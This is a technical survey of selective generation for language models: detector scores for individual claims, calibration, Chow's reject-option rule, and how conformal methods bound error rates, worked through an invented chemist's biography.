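# Letting language models abstain on uncertain claims with guaranteed error rates

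## Claims, detector scores and the choice to speak

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions in fluent prose that often mixes true and false statements. Selective generation lets a model withhold the parts of its output that are probably wrong. It requires an estimate of how likely each statement is to be true, and a rule for deciding from those estimates whether to speak or stay silent. Some of these rules are proven, under stated assumptions, to keep the average error rate at or below a level the user chooses.

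A response is the whole text a model gives to one prompt. A claim is one statement in the response that is true or false by itself. A detector score is a number attached to a claim, and a higher score always means the claim is more likely to be true. The system keeps claims that score above a chosen threshold and abstains on the rest, meaning it withholds them.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Maria Holm, an imaginary chemist. The model replies that Holm was a Danish chemist who studied in Copenhagen, published her first paper in 1938 and won a national science prize in 1951. That sentence contains five claims, which a detector scores as follows.

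| Claim | Detector score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Holm was a chemist. | 0.97 | yes |
| Maria Holm was Danish. | 0.91 | yes |
| Maria Holm studied in Copenhagen. | 0.84 | yes |
| Maria Holm published a first paper in 1938. | 0.66 | yes |
| Maria Holm won a national science prize in 1951. | 0.40 | no |

The last column is unknown when the system is in use. The system can keep all five claims, including the false one. It can delete the fifth, which leaves a shorter, correct biography. It can hedge by weakening a claim, such as writing "in the late 1930s" for "in 1938" or "possibly won a prize" for "won a prize". Or it can refuse the whole request and lose four true claims to avoid one false one. When a response holds a single claim, as in a trivia quiz, deleting and refusing have the same effect.

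### Splitting a response

Most systems use a language model to split answers into claims. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) includes a typical prompt. Under this prompt, the model must write facts that a reader can understand without seeing the question, so in "she won it in 1951" it has to replace "she" with a name and "it" with the prize. The model must also add nothing that the answer does not state.

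How finely to split text into claims is a matter of convention. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a statement that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim per state, and the California claim can be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists". The choice affects measured accuracy. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against Wikipedia. They found that 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences, because one wrong detail makes the whole sentence incorrect. Detectors also separated true claims from false ones better than they separated true sentences from false ones.

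Splitting a response into claims also introduces errors. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) compared automatically extracted claims with reference lists on two benchmarks. Its best system scored 0.81 and 0.74, where 1 means a complete match, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without special training, scored 0.73 and 0.65. Differences in wording may explain some of the shortfall, because the comparison matched strings of text. But a claim that the splitter misses never receives a detector score. It is lost if the system rebuilds the response from the claims it keeps, and stays in the response unchecked if the system deletes passages from the original text.

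A list of claims also gives the answer to the question the same weight as passing details. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six language models check claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on the claims that directly answered the question than on the supplementary ones.

### Where the scores come from

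Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

The score that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model gave the claim as it wrote it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a probability for the whole claim, if the model's operator makes these numbers available. But the model spreads probability over wordings as well as facts, so "Danish" and "from Denmark" split the probability even when both are right. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods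 on nine datasets of single claims, using three small open models. Token probability averaged an AUROC of 0.69 and failed on claims about the most obscure subjects.

Agreement between repeated samples needs only the ability to ask again. The system generates several more responses to the same prompt, and a second model estimates how strongly each one entails, that is implies, the claim. With m extra responses r₁ to rₘ, the score of a claim c is

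score(c) = (1/m) × [P(r₁ implies c) + … + P(rₘ implies c)].

If only four of ten further biographies clearly mention the prize, the prize claim scores 0.40. Bouchard and colleagues tested this score and close relatives on five commercial and open models, and the best of these scores reached between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and subject. Using more than five samples barely improved the results. The method misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, and it gives low scores to true details that the other samples leave out.

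Semantic entropy is a refinement for short answers. The system samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the fraction of answers in group k. For ten answers, H is 0 if they all share one meaning and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. High entropy signals doubt, so the detector score is −H. In a long response, the system must first turn each claim into a question, and many claims make poor questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of a performer who was an actor among other things. Asked for her profession, a model can truthfully answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next. Scores built on such questions reached only about 0.55 to 0.65 for claims.

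Even on short answers, semantic entropy misses some errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. For Qwen3 4B, a large share of the trivia answers had an entropy of practically zero, and these included both right answers and "confidently wrong" ones. No threshold can separate answers that share a score, so a stricter threshold cannot remove the errors from this most trusted group.

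That floor matters when a user asks for a low error rate. Phillips and colleagues used held-out questions to choose the most permissive threshold that kept the share of wrong answers among those given within the target, then applied it to new questions. For Ministral 8B on the biomedical set, entropy-based scores tuned to targets of 15% errors or fewer produced error rates far above those targets. Adding a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct, brought the error rate much closer to the target. Which signal works better depends on the model. On trivia, semantic entropy scored higher than the classifier for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81) and lower for Qwen3 4B (0.84 against 0.89). On the medical questions, the hardest of the three sets, adding the classifier to semantic entropy did not reliably bring errors closer to the target.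 The experiments don't show how common confident errors are in larger models and longer responses, but the argument about tied scores applies to any detector.

One can also ask the model how sure it is, which requires only chat access. In the comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, stated confidence did fairly well, averaging 0.72 for the small models, while the much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.84 as a judge of the same claims. Bouchard and colleagues, however, found stated confidence weaker than agreement between samples. The method is limited because the gaps in knowledge that cause an error also affect the model's judgement of it. When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for verdicts without a search tool, it accepted 69% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on the other.

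A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that reads the model's activations (the internal numbers computed while it processes text) rather than what the model writes about itself. It needs access to those activations and labelled examples. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in long responses. On Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe scored 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, and caught 72% of the invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. It is less suited to false links between real things, such as a meeting between two real people that never happened or a real book credited to the wrong author. The labels came from a language model with web search, which missed about a fifth of deliberately planted errors.

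A probe's performance also depends on its training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained probes on one question-answering dataset and tested them on nine; the best averaged 0.73. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a user with unfamiliar questions should expect a result closer to the lower figure. Obeso and colleagues tested refusal by stopping the model whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold, and found that when they reduced errors meaningfully, they also lost about half of the correct answers.

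The last kind of score uses evidence from outside the model. The system retrieves documents, and a second model judges whether they entail the claim. With search results, the small models in the study by Vazhentsev and colleagues rose from 0.72 to 0.78, still below GPT-4.1 without them. Checkers that use retrieval still miss many errors. The search-based ones that Zheng and colleagues compared accepted between 36% and 66% of unsupported claims. Medical claims are even harder to check. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a store of 30 million medical passages and the strongest of four search methods, and it refuted only 17% of the errors that clinicians had marked. Counting every claim with missing or conflicting evidence as an error raised the figure to 45%. Sometimes no passage in the store covers the point,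 and sometimes the passage and the claim can't be compared directly, as when one gives a drug dose in milligrams and the other in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

No kind of score is best in every setting. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on whole responses from three older, small models and found that their ranking changed almost completely from one dataset to another. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) addresses this problem by combining several scores in one statistical test with a controlled false alarm rate.

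### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures how well scores rank true claims above false ones. Calibration measures how closely scores match the share of claims that are true, so 80% of all claims that score 0.8 should be true. Scores can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If every score in the biography is halved, to 0.485, 0.455, 0.42, 0.33 and 0.20, the ranking remains perfect, but anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will expect about two true claims instead of four. If all five claims are given a score of 0.8, the calibration is exact because four of the five are true, but the scores are useless for finding the false one.

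Real detectors show the same split between ranking and calibration. Of the scores that Bouchard and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro's science and geography answers, the one that ranked claims best had values that differed from the observed share of true claims by more than 0.6 on average. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied more than 50 models on long tasks with a single exact answer, such as multiplying matrices. The adjustment that improved calibration most made ranking worse. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate and better calibrated, but their AUROC fell by 23%.

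Amit and colleagues also measured ranking within a single response, where many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 on the smallest units, such as one entry of a matrix. A detector can have a good overall AUROC because it separates easy prompts from hard ones, yet still fail to pick out the false item in a given response, which is what deletion requires. These figures may not carry over from matrix entries to biographical facts, but they are a reason for some suspicion of an AUROC pooled over many prompts.

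Neither property determines the threshold. Halving the original scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then keeps no claims instead of four. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports this problem with a probe that judges whole responses. The probe ranked responses better than a rival detector (0.89 against 0.86) but did worse at the usual threshold of 0.5. Its performance at that threshold dropped sharply on text from two models that made few errors.

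Calibrated scores help, but they still don't determine which claims to keep. If the five original scores were exact probabilities, keeping the top four claims would mean accepting 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.34 = 0.62 false claims on average, or about 15% of the claims kept. If errors were also independent, the chance that all four claims are true would be 0.97 × 0.91 × 0.84 × 0.66, or about 49%. The expected share of false claims looks tolerable, but the chance that all four are true looks poor, and the scores give no information about which measure matters to the user.

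In the biography, any threshold from 0.40 to just below 0.66 removes the false claim and keeps the other four. We can see this only from the last column of the table, and a system in use has only the scores. Its operator needs a way to choose a threshold and to work out what they can promise about the remaining claims.

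## The reject option and when withholding is better than answering

Long before language models existed, engineers worked on machines that can decline to answer, a choice they call the reject option. In 1957 C. K. Chow derived the best rule for using it in character recognition, where a machine reads letters and digits and may decline an unclear one. Chow's rule gives a threshold for declining whenever the penalties for an error and for an abstention are known.

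### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c. Let e be the probability that the system's answer to a question is wrong, given the information available to the system. Answering has an expected loss of e and abstaining has a loss of c, so the system should answer exactly when e ≤ c, though abstaining is equally good when e = c. Following this rule on every question also minimizes the average expected loss, because it minimizes each term in the average. If the system has several candidate answers, it should apply the rule to the most probable one, which has the lowest e.

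With c = 0.2, one error is as bad as five abstentions, and the system answers when it is at least 80% sure. This threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to an abstention. If a wrong drug dose is 50 times as bad as a referral to a pharmacist, c is 1/50 and the system needs to be at least 98% sure to answer.

Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, applied the rule to measurements in quantum physics, where researchers sometimes discard inconclusive results. They point out that if discarding carries no penalty, discarding everything is an optimal policy. Likewise, if a chatbot faces no penalty for abstaining, it can't do better than never answering. At the other extreme, the best guess between two options is wrong at most half the time, so a system choosing between two answers never needs to abstain if the penalty c is 0.5 or more.

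The rule can also take the form of a score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses one in which a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and an abstention earns 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

so answering pays when p is greater than τ. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

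### The trade-off between errors and abstentions

The system answers only when its error probability is at most the cost c, so a lower c means fewer errors and more abstentions. If the system's error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 over the questions it receives, it answers a fraction 2c of them, and its wrong answers make up a fraction c² of all questions.

| Cut-off c | Questions answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Error rate among answers given |
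|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 16 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 4 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 1 | 5% |

The first 20 abstentions prevent nine errors, the next 20 prevent seven, and the two groups after that prevent five and three. Each group prevents fewer errors because the system withholds its riskiest answers first. When the system lowers the cut-off slightly from c, each newly withheld answer has an error probability of about c, so it withholds about 1/c answers for each additional error it prevents. That is 2.5 answers at a cut-off of 0.4 and ten at 0.1, about nine of which would have been correct.

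This holds for any distribution of error probabilities. Chow showed in 1970 that if we plot errors against abstentions, the steepness of the curve at each point equals the cut-off. Combes and Ferrie use this result to explain why removing the last errors takes so many abstentions.

In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) derived a limit on how much Chow's rule can withhold. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and let R be the fraction of questions it withholds under the rule. Every withheld answer has an error probability above the cut-off c, so giving those answers would add errors on at least cR of all questions. That can't exceed μ, so R is at most μ/c. A system that is wrong 5% of the time and has a cut-off of 0.2 withholds at most a quarter of its answers.

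### Fixing a rate instead of a cost

Often nobody can put a price on silence. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note, errors and abstentions may come in different units, such as harm to patients and hours of staff time. An operator can instead set a limit on one rate and optimise the other. The first version fixes the target error rate α and answers as much as possible:

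maximise P(answer) subject to P(wrong | answer) ≤ α.

The second fixes a minimum answer rate ω and errs as little as possible:

minimise P(wrong | answer) subject to P(answer) ≥ ω.

The second version, which limits the abstention rate, suits a hospital whose staff can review only so many withheld cases a day. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with solving this version too.

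In both versions, the optimal rule is again a cut-off on the error probability. Suppose a rule answers one question with an error probability of 0.3 and withholds an equally common one with an error probability of 0.1. Swapping the two reduces errors without changing the answer rate, so the rule wasn't optimal for a fixed answer rate. It wasn't optimal for a fixed error rate either, because the swap leaves room under the limit to answer more questions. An optimal rule therefore never answers a question that is riskier than one it withholds. Franc and colleagues prove this in general and add that if many questions fall exactly at the cut-off, the system may have to answer a random subset of them to reach its limit.

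When the error rate among answers is fixed at a target α, the cut-off is usually higher than α. Questions with error probabilities below α bring the average down, so the system can also answer some questions with error probabilities above α until the average reaches the target. In the table, a 10% error rate among answers corresponds to a cut-off of 0.2.

The cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error, c, belongs in the cut-off for each question, and the resulting error rate is lower than c. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, suggests setting the target error rate equal to c. But if a fraction c of the answers given are wrong, each answer costs c on average, as much as an abstention, so the system does no better than if it never answered. With c = 0.2 in the table, Chow's rule costs 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 per question, while a target of 20%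 costs 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20, the same as never answering.

The two versions also need different data. To fix the answer rate at 80%, an operator can collect detector scores on a sample of questions and set the threshold at the 20th percentile, without knowing which answers are right. To fix the error rate, the operator needs answers labelled right or wrong. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues compared 18 methods for the fixed-answer-rate problem on 44 image and tabular datasets in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). They found no clear winner, and most methods did not differ significantly.

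### Several claims in one response

Chow's rule covers one answer at a time, but extending it to a response with many claims takes only a short argument if the costs add up. Suppose each false claim that the system keeps costs 1 and each claim that it deletes costs c. The expected cost of the response is then

(sum of eᵢ over the kept claims) + c × (number of deleted claims),

where eᵢ is the probability that claim i is false. Each claim contributes its own term, so the system can decide each one by itself and keep claim i exactly when eᵢ ≤ c. This is true however the claims depend on one another, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. If the model has confused Maria Holm with another chemist, several claims will be false together. Such clustering makes some biographies much worse than others, but it doesn't change the expected number of false claims.

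If we treat the detector scores for Holm's biography as exact probabilities and set the loss for each deleted claim at c = 0.2, we keep the first three claims and delete the publication date and the prize. The expected loss is 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.68, compared with 1.22 for keeping all five claims and 1.00 for deleting all five.

In a legal filing or a set of dosing instructions, a single false claim may make the whole response useless, so the losses from separate false claims don't add. The total loss is then 1 if any kept claim is false, plus c for each deleted claim. The system needs the probability that all the kept claims are true, which the individual scores don't determine. For example, two claims might each be 90% likely to be true, with c = 0.08.

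| Choice | Expected cost if errors are independent | Expected cost if both claims are true or both false |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Keep one | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Delete both | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The best choice changes from deleting both claims to keeping both, although every individual probability is the same.

Even without the joint probabilities, a system can tell that the chance of at least one false claim is at least the largest individual error probability and at most the sum of them all. For the first four claims about Holm, that chance is between 0.34 and 0.62. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.51.

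This kind of loss can also favor keeping a claim that is probably false. If the errors are independent and c is 0.3, the expected loss for Holm's biography is lowest when the system keeps all five claims, including the prize, which is more likely to be false than true. The expected loss is 0.80 for all five, compared with 0.81 for the first four and 0.86 for the first three. When a response probably contains an error already, one more false claim adds little to the loss. An operator can avoid this by limiting the response-level error, the chance that any kept claim is false. With a limit of 15%, and again assuming independence, the system keeps only the first two claims, which together have a 12% chance of containing an error.

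### How much abstention a target requires

For a system that gives or withholds whole answers, a short calculation shows the least it must withhold to reach a target error rate. Let μ again be the error rate without abstention, and suppose the target α is lower. If the system answers a fraction p of the questions and meets the target, its wrong answers make up at most αp of all questions. The answers it withholds make up 1 − p of all questions, and at most all of them are wrong. Together these must account for every error, so

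μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

abstention rate = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the minimum share of answers to withhold is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 are wrong. Withholding 156 of the wrong answers leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, just under 10%. Withholding only 140 of them would leave 100 errors among 860 answers, or 11.6%. The system must withhold more than 156 answers if any of those it withholds are correct.

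These figures come from Kotte's study, in which Qwen2.5 72B looked for names of people, places and organisations in news articles. Kotte tested six open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. The table gives averages for the five smaller models, with a target of 10%.

| Task | Error rate without abstention | Minimum abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into structured records | 0.03 | 0% |
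| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.42 | 35.6% |
| Finding names in text | 0.46 | 40.0% |
| Short factual questions | 0.62 | 57.8% |

For records and names, the error rate is an average loss that gives partial credit for partly correct outputs. The bound still holds because the loss on each output lies between 0 and 1. If the loss never exceeds some smaller amount M, M replaces the 1 in the denominator and the minimum rises.

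The minimum varies widely within a task. For factual questions, it was 37.9% on the trivia set and 78.2% on a set of questions typed into Google. It also falls as models improve. On humanities exam questions, it was 27.8% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 7.8% for the 72-billion one. Today's best models are much stronger than these, so their minimums should be lower on the same questions. An operator can estimate the minimum for their own system before building anything, because μ requires only a sample of graded answers. Kotte calculates that with 1,000 graded answers and a 10% target, one should subtract about 4.3 percentage points from the estimate to be confident in it.

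In practice, systems withhold far more than the minimum. On the trivia questions, the 14-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 34%, so a 10% target required withholding at least 26.7% of answers. Kotte's procedure withheld 99%. With a 20% target it withheld 27%, against a minimum of 17.5%. Part of the excess is a safety margin, needed because the threshold is chosen from a limited number of examples. Across all the models and detector scores, Kotte could certify almost no threshold at the 10% target for names, factual questions or exam questions. At a 40% target, the procedure certified 28% of the combinations of model, dataset and score for names, 13% for factual questions and 19% for exam questions. A system that may be wrong 40% of the time is useful for little besides sorting cases for human review.

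The rest of the excess comes from the detector. To reach the minimum, a detector must rank every wrong answer below every right one, which it can't do even with exact error probabilities. In the evenly spread example, μ is 0.25, so the minimum for a 10% target is 16.7%, but the best possible rule withholds 60%. It has to withhold questions with an error probability of 0.3, for example, even though the model would answer 70% of them correctly, because nobody can tell in advance which answers will be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the gap between a real system and a perfect ranking into five parts: this unavoidable uncertainty, the limits of the model, mistakes in ranking, noise from limited data, and flaws that arise from implementation or from changes in the data.

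### When the probabilities are only estimates

All of this assumes that the system knows e. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Detectors supply estimates, and some are very poor. On the Google questions in Kotte's study, the models' average confidence was 0.81, but their average error rate was 0.80.

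One reply is that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below the cut-off. With c = 0.2, the model should give any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

A wrong estimate increases the expected loss only when it and the true value e lie on opposite sides of c. The system then incurs a loss of e where it could have incurred c, or the reverse, so the increase is the distance between e and c. Since c lies between the estimate and e, this distance is never larger than the error in the estimate. The increase is therefore small when e is close to c, but it can be large when the estimate is far off. For example, if a detector gives an answer a 5% chance of being wrong when the true chance is 80%,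 a system with c = 0.2 answers, and its expected loss is 0.6 higher than if it had abstained.

So the reply holds for small errors in the estimates and fails for large ones. The estimates also tend to be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model how confident it had to be before answering. The model gave its own confidence too much weight relative to the instruction. When its confidence was above 50%, it answered more readily than a well-calibrated model would. Scoring rules like the one above reward a model for abstaining at the right times, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that they don't ensure it estimates its chance of being right accurately.

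If a detector's scores are off by different amounts for different kinds of answer, no single threshold can correct them. Suppose it scores dates too high and nationalities too low. A threshold that suits nationalities will let through too many false dates, and one that suits dates will delete too many true nationalities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data.

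The versions with a fixed rate only need the detector to rank answers correctly by risk, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. Franc and colleagues prove that any score with this property is enough, and give two methods for learning one from examples. Halving all the scores, as in the earlier example, breaks Chow's rule with a fixed c, but an operator who picks the threshold from labelled examples can halve the threshold too and keep the same claims. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* concludes that rescaling scores does little to close the gap to a perfect ranking, because it rarely changes their order.

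Labelled examples can thus replace accurate probabilities, but they can't fix a bad ranking. In tests by Phillips and colleagues, for example, semantic entropy gave near-identical top scores to right and wrong answers.

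## What a guaranteed error rate promises

An operator who chooses a threshold from labelled examples will want to tell users something like "the error rate is at most 10%". To make that claim precise, the operator has to specify which errors count, what the rate averages over, and who decides whether a claim is true. Two systems that define these differently can both meet a 10% limit while one shows its users several times as many false statements as the other.

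### Errors in single answers

A model might get 500 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. With a threshold on the detector score, it might answer only 200 of them and get 50 of those wrong. Its error rate is then 25% if we divide the 50 errors by the 200 questions it answered, or 5% if we divide them by all 1,000.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering and being wrong | 50 of all 1,000 questions | 5% |
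| Error rate among answers given | 50 of the 200 answers | 25% |
| Chance of answering when the model would be wrong | 50 of the 500 questions it would get wrong | 10% |

Published guarantees limit different error rates. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) limits the chance, across all questions, that the model answers and is wrong. *FACTTEST* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance that the model answers, counting only the questions it would get wrong. Most users probably take "error rate" to mean the share of given answers that are wrong, because those are the only answers they see.

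The chance of answering and being wrong equals the error rate among answers multiplied by the answer rate (25% × 20% = 5%). It also equals the chance of answering when the model would be wrong multiplied by the model's error rate without abstention (10% × 50% = 5%). When the answer rate is low, the error rate among answers can therefore be high even if the value in the first or last row of the table is small.

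In an extreme case, a system could answer a random tenth of the questions without using its detector. It would answer 10% of the questions the model would get wrong, and give wrong answers to 5% of all questions. Both figures match the table, but half of the system's answers would be wrong, the same share as if it never abstained.

The other two rates are also useful. A help desk that pays for each complaint cares about errors per 1,000 questions. The chance of answering when the model would be wrong measures how well a filter stops errors, regardless of how many the model makes. The error rate among answers is also harder to control than either of them, because a stricter threshold can raise it if most of the answers it removes are correct.

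### Errors in responses with several claims

For longer responses, the operator can limit either the chance that a response keeps at least one false claim (the response-level error) or the fraction of kept claims that are false (the false-claim share). If every response keeps ten claims and exactly one is false, the response-level error is 100% and the false-claim share is 10%.

Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Verification*, found a similar gap in real answers. They had several language models answer 59 questions about medical safety and first aid, and another model combine the results. Reference answers supported 89.4% of the claims, but only 55.7% of the responses were fully supported. Because the responses averaged about six claims each, a modest error rate per claim was enough to leave nearly half of the responses with at least one unsupported claim.

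A limit on response-level error is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average false-claim share. A response's false-claim share is 0 when all its kept claims are true and at most 1 otherwise, so the average share can't exceed the response-level error. A system that keeps response-level error to 10% therefore keeps the average share to 10% too, but a system that keeps the average share to 10% can have a much higher response-level error, as the ten-claim example shows.

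Papers limit the false-claim share in different ways. In *IntroConformal*, a study of models that describe images, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) compute the share for each response and then average over responses. Pooling all the claims can give a very different figure. If one response keeps only one claim, which is false, and another keeps nine true claims, the pooled share is 10%, but the average of the two shares is 50%. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) mainly limit response-level error, but they also prove a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, at least a chosen fraction of the kept claims is true. They found little gain from this looser requirement.

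The names of guarantees can also mislead, because the same term can refer to different guarantees. Mohri and Hashimoto call their guarantee "conformal factuality". *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) uses the same term for a guarantee that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct answer with high probability, so the set can include nine wrong answers and one right one.

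### Empty responses

An empty response contains no false claims, so by convention it counts as error-free under both measures. A system can therefore meet any target by deleting everything. Rahali and colleagues also tested biographies, with a target response-level error of 10%. Over many random splits of the data, an average of 9.4% of responses kept an unsupported claim, which meets the target, but 60% of responses were empty. All the errors were in the other 40%, so roughly 23% of the non-empty responses contained an unsupported claim.

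Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting two extra figures that the usual guarantee doesn't cover: the fraction of responses that keep at least one claim, and the fraction of those responses in which every kept claim is true.

### How splitting changes the rate

The false-claim share also depends on how finely the system splits a response into claims. If it keeps all five claims about Maria Holm, one of which is false, the share is 20%. A more thorough splitter might add "Maria Holm existed" and "Copenhagen is a city", which would lower the share to one in seven, or 14%. The same text, with the same error, would then meet a target of 15%. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore state their result about the share in terms of the list of claims instead of the finished text.

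True but irrelevant claims dilute the share in the same way. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested a small Llama model and five versions they had trained to be more factual. Among the versions that wrote at length, about two fifths of the long responses contained claims that were true but did not address the prompt. When the researchers stopped giving credit for such claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions.

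Response-level error is less sensitive to these choices. Adding "Copenhagen is a city" to the list doesn't make a false response true, and splitting one false sentence into a true claim and a false one still leaves a false claim. Splitting does let the system keep more of the response, because it can delete only the false claim.

The splitter can also give different results on the same text. When Amatya and colleagues ran their claim extractor and checker twice, they got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. The guarantee still holds despite this randomness if the system splits the calibration responses and the new ones in the same way. But it applies only to the splitter used in calibration, so an operator who replaces that splitter needs to calibrate again.

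### Averages over calibration sets

A calibration set is a random sample, so a different sample would have produced a different threshold. Some samples make the threshold too strict and others make it too lax. Many guarantees limit only the average error rate over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A method would satisfy a 10% guarantee of this kind even if half of the possible sets led to an error rate of 5% and the other half to 15%. The operator has only one set and can't tell which half it belongs to.

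A stronger promise adds a second number, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the system's error rate is at most α. If α and δ are both 10%, at least nine in ten calibration sets lead to an error rate of 10% or less, and the promise places no limit on the error rate for the rest. A company that calibrates separately for hundreds of customers may be content with a limit on the average error rate, since lax and strict thresholds balance out across customers. A hospital with one system has more reason to want the stronger promise.

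The stronger promise requires a larger safety margin, meaning the measured error rate must be further below the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare the margins for the two promises when the error rate is the chance of answering and being wrong. With n calibration examples, the average promise needs a margin of (1 − α)/n, and the stronger promise needs √(ln(1/δ)/2n) if Hoeffding's bound is used. For α = δ = 10%, the margins are as follows.

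| Calibration examples | Margin for the average promise | Margin for the promise with δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 points | 10.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.09 points | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.009 points | 1.1 points |

With 100 examples, the larger margin exceeds the 10% target, so no threshold qualifies even if the system makes no errors. An exact binomial calculation gives a sharper bound. If a fixed policy makes no errors in 100 examples, its error rate is below 2.3%, with 90% confidence. But every calculation needs a minimum amount of data. The method of Nie and colleagues sets its threshold from questions that the model got wrong. With α and δ at 10%, it declines every new question unless the calibration set contains at least 22 such questions.

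Searching over many thresholds can widen the margin further. Atabuzzaman and colleagues calibrate on 400 images and consider up to 20,000 thresholds. If they test each threshold at a level of 10% with δ = 10%, they can promise a false-claim share of at most 17% for all of them at once.

To measure how much the error rate varies in practice, Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 prompts in half, set the threshold on one half and measured the response-level error on the other. The measured error averaged close to the target, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that spread comes from measuring the error on only 25 prompts, so the system's true error rate varies less. Still, an operator with 25 labelled responses and a target of 10% could plausibly get a true rate of 15%.

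### Averages over prompts

Most guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over all the prompts the system receives. Suppose 90% of requests are for biographies of famous people, where 5% of responses contain a false claim, and 10% are for biographies of obscure people, where 55% do. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the system meets a 10% guarantee. But a user who asks only about obscure people gets a false claim in 55% of responses.

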